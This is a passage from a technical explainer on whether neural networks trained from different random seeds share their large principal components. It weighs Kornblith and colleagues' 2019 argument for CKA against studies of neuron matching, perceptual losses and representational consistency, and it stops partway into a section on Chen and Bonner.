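# Whether neural networks trained from different random initialisations share their large principal components, and what this means for comparing representations

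## What it means for two networks to share a principal component

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a sequence of layers to produce an output, such as a label. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. Two networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random weights, usually reach nearly the same accuracy, but a neuron in one network has no particular relation to the neuron in the same position in the other.

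In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) claimed that networks trained from different random initialisations share their large principal components, which are the few directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They argued that a measure of similarity should take this into account. It is not obvious what it means for two networks to share a direction, because a direction is a weighting of neurons and the neurons of the two networks are unrelated.

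### Representations, seeds and a three-neuron example

To get a layer's representation, we run n inputs (the examples) through a trained network, record the layer's activations in a table X with one row per example and one column per neuron, and centre the table by subtracting each column's mean. Centring matters because many networks set negative activations to zero, so their raw activations are never negative. The largest direction in the raw table may then reflect little more than the average activation, in which case two networks would share it for a trivial reason.

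The seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, most importantly the initial weights. "Across seeds" means between networks whose training setups differ only in the seed.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and is shown four photographs, two of cats and two of trucks. The table gives the activations in three versions of the layer.

| Photograph | Original neurons | Reordered | Rotated |
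|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 2, −1, 0 |
| Cat B | 2, −1, 0 | 0, 2, −1 | 0.4, −2.2, 0 |
| Truck A | −2, 0, 1 | 1, −2, 0 | −1.2, 1.6, 1 |
| Truck B | −2, 0, −1 | −1, −2, 0 | −1.2, 1.6, −1 |

In the original version, neuron 1 separates cats from trucks, neuron 2 separates the two cats, and neuron 3 separates the two trucks. The reordered version has the same neurons in a different order. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning*, every trained network has many equivalents of this kind, because permuting the neurons of a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, doesn't change the function the network computes. The rotated version replaces neuron 1 with 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2, and replaces neuron 2 with −0.8 times neuron 1 plus 0.6 times neuron 2.

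The relations between the photographs are the same in all three versions, although the columns differ. The cats are always at distance 2 from each other and 4.24 from either truck. The inner product of the two cats' rows is always 3, and the inner product of a cat's row and a truck's row is always −4. The table of all these inner products is the Gram matrix, XXᵀ. A rotation R turns X into XR but leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because RRᵀ is the identity and so (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The same holds for a permutation, since a permutation matrix times its transpose is also the identity.

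The Gram matrix is unchanged by rotation, so it discards the individual neurons' axes. These axes can be special because networks apply their nonlinear functions to each neuron separately. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that individual axes in language models agree to some extent between systems, which a rotation-invariant analysis misses, although the systems align less well along their native axes than under the best rotation.

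### The half of the decomposition that two networks have in common

Any matrix X has a singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of neurons. The first, v₁, is the weighting of neurons along which the examples spread out most, and each later vᵢ is the one with the most spread among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure the spread. The columns of U are also perpendicular unit vectors, but each has n entries, one per example. The vector Xvᵢ lists the examples' positions along vᵢ, called their component scores. It equals σᵢuᵢ, so uᵢ is the same list up to scale. The squared singular value λᵢ = σᵢ² is the component's eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance the component explains. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order.

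For the cats and trucks, the eigenvalues are 16, 2 and 2, so the first component accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. Its direction v₁ is (1, 0, 0) in the original layer, (0, 1, 0) in the reordered one and (0.6, −0.8, 0) in the rotated one. Its pattern u₁ is (½, ½, −½, −½) in all three layers, which separates the cats from the trucks.

V is no use for comparing networks because its entries refer to the neurons of one layer, and if two layers differ in width, their v vectors have different lengths. The entries of U refer to the photographs, which are the same for both networks. In *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021) therefore take the top left singular vector of each network's features and measure the angle between the vectors from two networks. They note that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly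 perpendicular, so with 50,000 images a cosine close to 1 is very unlikely to be luck. However, they decompose the feature matrix without centring it first. They checked that the entries of the vector are not all identical, but this rules out only the most extreme form of the problem with average activations.

Two networks share a component if the corresponding u vectors are nearly equal up to sign, since u and −u describe the same component. They share a *large* component only if the eigenvalue is also large in both, because a large component of one network could in principle be a small component of the other.

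### Why subspaces are the safer comparison

Matching single u vectors goes wrong when two eigenvalues are close. In the example, the contrast between the cats and the contrast between the trucks both have eigenvalue 2. Suppose that one training run ends with 2.1 for the cats and 1.9 for the trucks, and another run with the reverse. The second component is then the cat contrast in the first network and the truck contrast in the other, so the inner product of the two second u vectors is zero. Someone comparing components rank by rank would conclude that the networks share nothing after the first component, even though both networks have both contrasts at nearly the same strength and their second and third u vectors span the same plane.

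The Davis–Kahan theorem, a result from 1970, limits how far eigenvectors can turn when a matrix changes. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. Let G and H be two symmetric matrices, here the Gram matrices of the two networks, and let λ stand for the eigenvalues of G. The angle θ between their j-th eigenvectors satisfies

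sin θ ≤ 2‖H − G‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁),

where ‖H − G‖ is the largest factor by which H − G stretches any vector. The denominator is the gap to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue. With the numbers above, both the difference between the matrices and the gap are 0.2, so the bound is 2, and since a sine never exceeds 1 this is no constraint at all.

The only gaps that affect the bound for the subspace spanned by components r to s are those at its two edges. Here these gaps are 13.9 and 1.9, and the bound for the plane is about 0.3, while the true value is zero. Two subspaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. If the columns of U are the chosen u vectors of one network and the columns of W are those of the other, the singular values of UᵀW are the cosines of these angles. If every cosine is 1, the subspaces coincide. According to *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional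 stochastic blockmodel* (2010), the original theorem concerns subspaces to avoid the problems caused by repeated eigenvalues.

Trained networks do have spectra like this. Liu and colleagues found that the top u vectors agreed closely between networks, while the second to sixth, compared one at a time, did not. In their table of explained variance, the first component has 56.7 per cent, the next nine have between 8.2 and 3.1 per cent each, and the eleventh has 0.09 per cent. The sixth component is only 0.24 percentage points from its nearest neighbour, whereas the drop after the tenth is 3 points. The networks may really differ after the first component, or nearly equal components may swap places and mix from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues do not propose the second explanation, but their numbers are consistent with it, and comparing the span of components 2 to 10 as a whole would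 be a way to test it.

Comparing subspaces is informative only when they are small relative to the number of examples, because large subspaces agree automatically. For example, centred responses to four photographs can form at most three perpendicular patterns, so any two networks with three components each will share all three.

### The argument of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues make their case for shared components in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four links:

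1. Networks from different seeds have similar large principal components.
2. Euclidean distances between examples depend mainly on the large components.
3. Distances between examples are therefore similar across networks.
4. A measure of similarity should therefore not discard the scale of directions, meaning how much variance each one has.

The conclusion contradicts the view, which Kornblith and colleagues attribute to Raghu and colleagues (2017), that a measure of similarity should not change when a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix A. The argument for this view is a good one, since then multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of A leaves the network's output unchanged.

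If we stretch neuron 2 in the original layer tenfold, the next layer can undo this by dividing its weights on that neuron by ten. But the two cats are now 20 apart and each is only 10.8 from either truck, so each cat is now more like a truck than like the other cat. A measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations gives the stretched and unstretched layers the same score. Kornblith and colleagues object that, for the same reason, such a measure cannot distinguish a pair of networks that match only in their large components from a pair that match only in their small ones.

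The steps in the argument need different kinds of support. Whether networks trained from different seeds agree is an empirical question, and the only evidence presented with the argument is a pair of plots in which test images from CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) have similar positions on the first two components of two networks. Distances depend on large components as a matter of arithmetic, but how strongly they do so depends on the eigenvalues. If the three eigenvalues in the example had been equal, no component would have dominated. Shared u vectors give similar distances only if the eigenvalues are similar too, a condition the argument does not make explicit.

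The final step is a judgement about the purpose of a comparison, and it also assumes that distances between activations are meaningful. Kornblith and colleagues support this assumption by citing the success of style transfer and perceptual losses, image-processing methods that use a network's activations to measure how alike two images are. That seems like reasonable evidence that distances are useful for some purposes. But two networks with different distances need not differ in any way that matters to their task, as the argument about the inverse of A shows.

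### What the earlier studies looked for

When Kornblith and colleagues wrote, the literature seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They cite Raghu and colleagues and a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues as suggesting that intermediate layers have little in common across initialisations. Li and colleagues had earlier found more mixed results.

Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random initialisation. The networks reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. To match neurons one to one, the researchers correlated every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of another and searched for the pairing with the highest total correlation. Some pairs were almost perfectly correlated. But in the first convolutional layer 17 per cent of neurons had no partner with a correlation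 above 0.5, and in the next four layers the figures were 37, 63, 92 and 75 per cent.

A neuron can lack a counterpart in another layer even when the two layers have identical Gram matrices. In the cats-and-trucks example, the original neuron 2 has a correlation of at most 0.43 with any neuron of the rotated layer, so it would count as unmatched. Li and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that one network might use six neurons to span a subspace of faces and another only five, which leaves the sixth without a counterpart. They then predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other network. This worked in the first two layers, where on average 4.7 and 2.5 neurons were enough, but it worked poorly in the deeper three for reasons they could not fully explain. They concluded that networks have low-dimensional subspaces in common but span them with different basis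 vectors, which is close to what Kornblith and colleagues later said. The main difference is that Li and colleagues did not weight neurons by their variance. Correlation ignores how strongly a neuron varies, and for the prediction experiment they rescaled all neurons to equal variance so that the most active ones would not dominate the result.

Researchers still match neurons. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) does so to combine similar layers within a network. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues correlated every pair of neurons across five seeds over 100 million tokens of text and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently respond to the same inputs. Larger models do not seem to share a larger fraction of their neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026),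 Dravid, Bahri and colleagues matched neurons between different families of models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that the number of recurring neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7. By that rule, a model with ten times as many neurons has three to five times as many recurring ones, so their share falls by half or more.

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for matching groups of neurons instead of matching single neurons. They did this because, as in the argument about invertible matrices, the next layer receives only weighted sums of activations, so two groups of neurons that span the same subspace pass on the same information. Two groups, one from each network, match if the distance from each neuron to the span of the other group is at most a fixed fraction of that neuron's length. The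 similarity of two layers is the proportion of their neurons in the largest possible match.

By this standard, most convolutional layers in the image classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained had very low similarity, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and the output were often more similar. Wang and colleagues attributed this to both networks receiving the same images and having to produce the same labels.

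This test is much stricter than it sounds. If every neuron in two layers has 80 per cent of its squared length inside the other layer's span and 20 per cent outside it, each neuron lies at a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45, of its own length from that span. At any tolerance below that, no neuron qualifies and the similarity is zero, although the networks share most of their variance. The score also counts neurons, so one that barely varies affects it as much as one that varies a lot. Two networks can therefore score near zero and still agree on their large components. Wang and colleagues ended by asking whether the two networks really learn completely different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong metric.

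## Why Euclidean distances depend mostly on the large components

Algebra is enough to check the second step in the 2019 argument, that distances depend mainly on the large components. The answer depends partly on whether we care about the overall size of the distances or about which pairs are near and which are far.

### Splitting a distance into components

The decomposition X = UΣVᵀ expresses the row for example i as a sum in which component k contributes σₖuᵢₖ along the direction vₖ. Subtracting row j from row i leaves σₖ(uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ) along each direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the two examples is then

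dᵢⱼ² = Σₖ λₖ(uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ)².

Each component adds its eigenvalue times the squared difference between the two examples' entries in uₖ to the squared Euclidean distance. Statisticians use the same identity for other distances. *The Correspondence Analysis Platform for Uncovering Deep Structure in Data and Information* (2008), for instance, applies it to the chi-squared distance between rows of a table of counts.

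In the cats-and-trucks example, the squared distance between cat A and truck A is 18. The first component contributes 16 and the other two contribute 1 each. The two cats have the same score on the first component, so their squared distance of 4 comes entirely from the component that contrasts them.

Averaged over all pairs of different examples, a component's share of the squared distance is exactly its share of the total variance, for any data. Each uₖ has length one, and its entries sum to zero because the columns of X have mean zero. The average of (uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ)² over these pairs is therefore 2/(n − 1) for every component, so the mean squared distance is 2Σₖλₖ/(n − 1). For the four photographs, the six squared distances add up to 80. The first component contributes 64 of this, or 80 per cent, which is also its share of the variance.

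### The size of distances and their pattern

A component can contribute a lot to the mean squared distance without affecting which pairs are near and which are far. For example, a component that added exactly 50 to every squared distance could account for most of the mean without changing the order of the pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, make this distinction for cosine similarity in language models, where a neuron with a large but constant activation makes all words look alike without affecting which words look more alike than others.

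To see how much each component contributes to the pattern, suppose that the scores on component k are normally distributed with variance aₖ = λₖ/(n − 1), and that scores on different components are independent. The difference between two random examples' scores then has variance 2aₖ. The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance s has mean s and variance 2s², so component k contributes 2aₖ to the mean squared distance and 8aₖ² to the variance of squared distances over pairs. Adding up the components gives

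mean = 2Σₖaₖ and variance over pairs = 8Σₖaₖ².

A component with ten times the variance of another therefore has ten times the effect on the size of distances and a hundred times the effect on their pattern. The table gives the shares for two invented spectra.

| Spectrum | Component variance | Share of mean squared distance | Share of variation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four components | 100 | 77% | 94% |
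| | 25 | 19% | 6% |
| | 4 | 3% | 0.15% |
| | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| One large, many small | 10 (one component) | 9% | 91% |
| | 0.1 (a thousand components together) | 91% | 9% |

In the first spectrum, the large components determine most of both the size of the distances and their pattern across pairs. In the second, the thousand small components account for almost all of the distance but very little of the pattern. Together they add about 200 to the squared distance of every pair, with a standard deviation of only 9, because a thousand independent contributions average out. The large component adds 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. It would take 100 small components to match the large one's effect on the size of distances, but 10,000 to match its effect on the pattern.

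Real components are neither normal nor independent. For independent scores of any distribution, the factor 8 becomes 2(κ + 1), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is 3 for a normal distribution. A component that splits the examples into two equal halves has κ = 1 and counts half as much as the formula suggests, whereas one on which a few examples have extreme scores can count many times more. Scores can also be uncorrelated without being independent. In the example, the two small components together add 4 to the squared distance between objects of the same kind and 2 to the squared distance between objects of different kinds, so they slightly reduce the contrast that the first component creates. The squared weighting is best treated as a good guide to orders of magnitude.

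Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much Euclidean distances in real models depend on a few dimensions, using individual neurons instead of components. They took 500,000 random pairs of words or word pieces from Wikipedia articles, removed the neurons with the highest variance, and correlated the distances before and after. In the ninth layer of the language model GPT-2, which has 768 neurons, the distances after removing one neuron still explained 99 per cent of the variance in the original distances. After removing three, they explained 0.2 per cent. A plausible reason for the sudden drop is that the three neurons carry much the same signal, so the distances change little while any one of them remains. In that case the three would form a single large component. In the last layer of BERT, another language model, the distances after removing five neurons still explained 98.9 per cent of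 the variance.

### What is exactly true

The claim that distances depend mostly on the large components is therefore exactly true of the mean squared distance if those components hold most of the variance. It is approximately true of the pattern of distances across pairs under a weaker condition, that they hold most of the sum of squared variances. If the spectrum is flat, neither condition holds. With a thousand equal components, each has a thousandth of the influence, and the squared distances of different pairs vary by only about 4.5 per cent of their mean.

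The 2019 argument depends on the version about pattern, because it concerns whether the same examples are near each other in two networks. Suppose two networks have the second spectrum in the table, share the one large component, and are otherwise unrelated. Their squared distances then have a correlation of 0.91, although 91 per cent of each network's variance lies in components the other lacks. This supports the argument, because sharing a single component can be enough for distances to agree. But it also makes agreement between distances weak evidence about the rest of the representation. The same is true of linear CKA, the similarity measure that Kornblith and colleagues propose, because it also weights components by squared variance when the spectra match.

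The arithmetic relates variance to distances within one network, and it gives no reason to expect that networks share the components with the most influence. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) computed a table of similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects for each of 162 vision models, and broke each table into 50 patterns with no negative entries. For each pattern, they measured how consistently it recurs in the other models and how much it contributes to reconstructing the model's own table. The correlation between the two was 0.01. This shows that the patterns that contribute most to a model's similarities need not be the ones that models share most. It does not contradict the claim about seeds, because the models differ in design, training data and objective, and the patterns are not principal components.

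### Near neighbours

The shares above are averages over all pairs, and they can be badly wrong for pairs that are close together. If a large component separates clusters of examples, two examples in the same cluster have nearly the same score on it, so it adds almost nothing to the distance between them. The small components then determine which members of the cluster are nearest to each other.

Suppose that, in the first spectrum, the component with variance 100 takes only the values 10 and −10, and the component with variance 25 takes only the values 5 and −5. The examples then fall into four clusters. Within each cluster, the components with variances 4 and 1 determine every distance, although they have less than 4 per cent of the total variance. If two networks shared the two large components but had unrelated small ones, their squared distances would have a correlation of 0.997. However,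 an example's nearest neighbour in one network would be no more likely than any other member of its cluster to be its nearest neighbour in the other network.

Training a classifier pushes images of different classes apart, which could explain the agreement Kornblith and colleagues found between seeds. To check, they computed CKA separately within each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and averaged the results. The values were similar to those for all images together, so the agreement isn't due only to the separation of the classes. However, CKA within a class still gives the most weight to the largest components within that class, so this result doesn't establish that the networks agree on nearest neighbours.

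In a more relevant experiment, they replaced the inner product between two examples with exp(−d²/2σ²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance d between the examples grows. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. When σ is 0.8 times the median distance, a pair at the median distance has a value of 0.46. When σ is 0.2 times the median, the same pair has a value of about 0.000004, so only much closer pairs contribute noticeably. Kornblith and colleagues used each version to match the layers of image classifiers trained from different initialisations. They identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time with the wide bandwidth, the same as with linear CKA, and 80.6 per cent of the time with the narrow one.

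This could mean that networks agree less about close pairs than about distant ones. Or there may be too few pairs close enough to count, especially if a long tail of small components keeps all examples well apart. Not all the broader evidence suggests agreement on distant pairs. Mahner and colleagues cite work in which mainly local neighbourhoods remain shared between models after a correction for width and depth.

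### Cosine distance, averages and rescaling

The decomposition is specific to Euclidean distance. One minus the cosine similarity of two rows is half the squared Euclidean distance between them after each is scaled to length one. The scaling factor differs between examples, so the spectrum alone no longer determines each component's share. Large components still tend to matter most, but examples with long activation vectors lose their extra influence.

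Cosine similarity, unlike Euclidean distance, also depends on where the origin is. In the original cats-and-trucks layer, the cosine between the two cats is 0.6 and the cosine between a cat and a truck is −0.8. Adding 10 to the third neuron for every photograph leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged but raises every cosine above 0.9. Timkey and van Schijndel found a real case of this in the last layer of the language model XLNet, where one neuron had an average activation of 180 and the average for the others was about −0.08. An average like this does not affect Euclidean distances. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that the top component of uncentred features agrees between networks. To the extent that this component reflects the average activation, its agreement has no bearing on distances between examples.

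Correlation distance, which is common in neuroscience, is cosine distance computed after subtracting each example's average over neurons. This average depends on the neurons' axes, so a rotation changes the result. The correlation between the two cats is 0.65 in the original layer and 0.84 in the rotated one, although their Euclidean distance is 2 in both. Two networks with identical Gram matrices can therefore have different correlation distances.

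Rescaling the neurons changes the spectrum, and therefore how much each component contributes to the distance. Standardising, which divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, stops a single high-variance neuron from dominating, but it does not give the components equal variance. If a hundred neurons carry the same signal, each has variance 1 after standardising, but together they form a component with variance 100.

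Whitening gives every component the same variance, so the squared distance between examples i and j is proportional to Σₖ(uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ)². In the example, this makes all four photographs equally far apart, so the distances no longer distinguish cats from trucks. The same happens whenever n examples have n − 1 components with nonzero variance. Whitening a layer with more neurons than examples will therefore usually make all the distances equal.

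### Perceptual losses as evidence that distances are meaningful

The 2019 argument also needs distances to be meaningful, and its evidence for this is the success of perceptual losses and style transfer.

A perceptual loss is used to train networks that produce images, for example by enlarging a small photograph. Training such a network to match the correct image pixel by pixel tends to give blurry results. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016) instead passes both the output and the correct image through a network already trained to classify photographs, and uses the squared Euclidean distance between their activations, divided by a constant. Reducing this distance yields better images, which is evidence that it captures something about how images look.

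Style transfer is less direct evidence. The method in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) redraws a photograph in the style of a painting by minimising two quantities. The first compares the content of the photograph and the new image using the squared difference between their activations. The second compares the style of the painting and the new image using tables of correlations between filters across positions in each image. Only the first relies on distances between examples' activations. The tables are also called Gram matrices, but they relate filters within one image, whereas the Gram matrix XXᵀ relates different examples.

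Practitioners also adjust the distances. LPIPS, a widely used perceptual metric, weights each layer's channels to favour the more "perceptual" ones (*Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks*, 2020). Practitioners must also choose a network and a layer. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023) compares 14 pretrained networks at four layers each, and notes that earlier work often left out the effect of the layer. Some distances can still be useful, but these choices make it hard to infer that raw Euclidean distances are meaningful in whichever layer a researcher compares.

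A more serious problem is that perceptual losses also work with untrained networks. In *Understanding and Simplifying Perceptual Distances*, Amir and Weiss took sets of 50 similar images, such as slightly shifted crops of one photograph, and searched for the image with the smallest total distance to all 50. The result was blurry when they measured distance between pixels, but sharp when they measured it between the activations of VGG, a standard image classifier. VGG with random weights did as well as the trained version.

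Amir and Weiss also used a test in which people see an image patch and two distorted copies and choose the copy that looks more like the original. Earlier work had found random networks much worse than trained ones at predicting these choices. Amir and Weiss closed most of the gap by taking a vote among 20 random networks and making the first layer's filters insensitive to overall brightness. They then proved that, in a simple random convolutional network of infinite width, the distance between two images measures how much the distributions of small patches differ between corresponding regions. A metric that compares the patches directly, without a deep network, predicted people's choices about as well as trained VGG.

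Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Generic Perceptual Loss for Modeling Structured Output Dependencies*, reached a similar conclusion on another task. They trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes and added a perceptual loss on its output. Without this loss, the network scored 69.60 per cent on a measure of overlap between predicted and correct regions. With VGG19 as the loss network, the score rose to 71.25 per cent with random weights and 71.19 per cent with trained ones. Across six loss networks, the scores with random and trained weights never differed by more than 0.07 points, while the choice of network changed the score by more than 2 points. Weights trained on photographs might not be expected to help here, because the inputs to the loss network were maps of labels. But in a smaller experiment on enlarging photographs, random and trained weights also produced images of similar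 visual quality.

If distances in an untrained network also work as a perceptual loss, the success of perceptual losses is mostly evidence about convolutional architecture. It gives little support to the idea that the large components that training produces are the meaningful ones.

The problem with near neighbours also applies to the argument from perceptual losses. A perceptual loss compares an output with its own target, and once training is under way these are two versions of the same picture. Their scores on the components that separate dogs from ships will be almost identical, so the useful part of the distance may well come from components that contribute little to distances between random photographs. One could test this directly by deleting either the large or the small components from the loss network's features and checking which deletion does more damage.

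For language models, Timkey and van Schijndel came closer to such a test, and their results go against the 2019 claim. They set individual neurons to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the neurons that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. Many of these neurons responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

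They also compared the models' cosine similarities between words with people's judgements of how similar the words are. Standardising the neurons improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean and then removing the seven largest principal components generally helped too, though not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, so part of the benefit comes from centring. But centring alone brought no substantial gain in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because one to three neurons with very high variance still determined which words counted as similar.

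## Measurements of what networks from different seeds share

Researchers have mainly used image classifiers to test whether networks from different seeds share their large principal components. The first test covered two components in a single pair of networks, and a later one covered tens of thousands of components across twenty networks.

### The evidence in the 2019 paper

Kornblith and colleagues illustrate their argument with a two-panel plot. The left panel plots each image in the CIFAR-10 test set as a dot, positioned by its scores on the first two principal components of an intermediate layer. The same two scores determine the dot's colour, so colour changes smoothly across the cloud. The right panel keeps each image's colour but positions it by its scores on the first two components of the same layer in a second network with a different initialisation. Similar colours stay together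 in the right panel, whereas unrelated components would scramble them. Images with similar scores in one network therefore have similar scores in the other.

This picture covers only one layer of one pair of networks, gives no number, and leaves out every component after the second. A less well-known analysis near the end of the paper includes later components. Let X and Y be the two networks' representations of the same images, and let uᵢ be the i-th unit eigenvector of the first network's Gram matrix, XXᵀ. Multiplying uᵢ by XXᵀ gives λᵢuᵢ, which points in the same direction and has length λᵢ. Kornblith and colleagues multiply uᵢ by the second network's Gram matrix, YYᵀ. If the second network has the same component with the same eigenvalue, the result is again λᵢuᵢ. If not, the length or direction will differ, so they record both the length of YYᵀuᵢ and the cosine of its angle with uᵢ.

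The original cats-and-trucks layer has eigenvalues 16, 2 and 2. Suppose a second network separates cats from trucks with the same eigenvalue of 16, contrasts the two cats with an eigenvalue of 6, and responds identically to the two trucks. Multiplying the cat–truck pattern by the second network's Gram matrix scales it by 16 without changing its direction, so the networks share this component fully. The contrast between the cats also keeps its direction, but is scaled by 6 instead of 2. The contrast between the trucks becomes zero because the second network doesn't distinguish them.

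In the CIFAR-10 networks, the two Gram matrices acted similarly on the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The subspace where they acted similarly had far fewer dimensions than the layers. The average pooling layer just before the output has 64 neurons, but its subspace had only about 10 dimensions, which Kornblith and colleagues point out is the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

The analysis is good evidence that the networks share about ten large components, but poor evidence about the other 54 dimensions, because the procedure understates the similarity of small components. Suppose that 99 per cent of the squared length of uᵢ lies along a component of the second network with eigenvalue 1, and the remaining 1 per cent lies along that network's largest component, with eigenvalue 100. Multiplying by YYᵀ stretches the second part a hundred times more than the first. The cosine between uᵢ and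 the result is then only 0.20, although the component is almost the same in both networks. Principal angles between the two 64-dimensional subspaces would be more informative, since 64 is small relative to the 10,000 test images.

The paper also reports that linear CKA between networks of the same width (the number of channels in each layer) rises towards 1 as width increases. It levels off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. Networks are generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network in the experiment.

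Two networks can have a CKA close to 1 and still differ a lot in their small components. For example, suppose that they share one component with 90 per cent of the variance, and the other 10 per cent is spread evenly over a hundred components that they don't share at all. Their CKA is 0.81/(0.81 + 100 × 0.001²), or 0.9999. So the width result is evidence that wide networks agree very closely on their largest components, but it doesn't show whether they agree on the others. Mahner and colleagues also cite recent work in which the width and depth of models inflate measures of similarity, so some of the rise may be an artefact.

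### Single images and class averages

The most detailed study of distances across seeds comes from neuroscience, where researchers often use a single trained network as a model of the visual system. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) asked how much the results might depend on the network's seed. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The copies saw the same images in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Their accuracies were between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent.

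The researchers then showed each network 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and computed the distance between every pair of images in every layer, giving a table of 499,500 distances per layer and network. To compare two networks, they correlated the two tables and squared the result, which they call representational consistency. This is a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), the standard way to compare a model with a brain. The figures below are averages over all 45 pairs of the ten networks.

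Consistency was high in the first layer and fell steadily with depth. In the last layer, it depended heavily on the distance measure and on whether the comparison used single images or the average activation for each class.

| Last layer of All-CNN-C | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Class averages | 0.88 | 0.95 |

These are squared correlations, so 0.44 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.66 and 0.74 to one of 0.86.

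The second row supports the 2019 claim. Averaging 100 images of a class removes almost all variation within it, so distances between class averages depend almost entirely on the components that separate classes. Ten class averages span at most nine dimensions, which is close to the ten or so shared dimensions in the earlier analysis. To check whether averaging alone produces the agreement, Mehrer and colleagues also averaged random groups of images. The consistency of these averages was lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.81.

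The low values in the first row limit the claim, because they can't come only from pairs of images in the same class. Those pairs account for only 49,500 of the distances, about 10 per cent. The distance between an image of a cat and an image of a truck also depends on where each lies within its own class, and those positions differ between networks much more than the positions of the classes do. For pairs within a class alone, consistency fell with depth by about as much as it did for all pairs. The researchers conclude that networks place the classes similarly but arrange the individual images within them differently.

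This seems to conflict with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA within a class is about as high as CKA over all images. However, their within-class figure mainly reflects the largest components within each class, and it is not squared. The results could both be right if networks share one or two large components within each class, such as the colour of the background, and differ on many smaller ones, but neither study tested this.

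Kornblith and colleagues made their claim about Euclidean distances, so the consistency of 0.74 for Euclidean distance is the fairer test of it. Correlation distance changes under rotation, which can make networks look more different than they are. Subtracting each neuron's mean activation removes part of this problem, but it raised consistency for correlation distance only slightly.

However, Mehrer and colleagues suspect that Euclidean distance scores higher partly because it depends on the overall strength of the activations. An image that produces strong activations in every network will be far from most other images in every network. When they scaled each image's activations to length one before computing Euclidean distances, consistency was lower. The networks do share overall strength, but we can learn less from it about how they organise images than the table suggests.

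Across the layers of All-CNN-C, those that separated the classes best were the least consistent between seeds, with a correlation of −0.92. If agreement came mainly from class structure, one would expect the opposite. But depth affects both quantities, so the researchers also varied class separation within a single layer using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step.

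With a dropout rate of 60 per cent, the images clustered more tightly around their class averages, and the consistency of the last layer rose from 0.44 to 0.65. At 80 per cent the clusters were tighter still, but the class averages themselves agreed less (0.74 instead of 0.88) and overall consistency fell. This pattern is expected from the arithmetic of distances, because tighter clusters give the class components a larger share of the variance, which makes distances agree more as long as the networks share those components.

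Mehrer and colleagues found that consistency between networks dropped about as much when only the initial weights changed as when the networks were trained on two separate sets of images from the same ten categories. They recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions from groups of them.

The researchers also found this result in a larger network when they trained ten copies of AlexNet, an older but widely used image classifier, on ImageNet. Consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62 per cent, but rose to 84 per cent in the penultimate layer. So agreement doesn't always decline all the way to the output, and 0.44 is not typical of a network's final layers. In a second, seven-layer architecture trained on CIFAR-10, consistency fell only to 71 per cent.

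### How far down the spectrum agreement reaches

Testing components individually can show where in the spectrum the agreement stops, which tables of distances can't do because they combine all the components. Chen and Bonner (2025) ran such a test in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, using 20 copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The copies differed only in their initial weights and learned to classify Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

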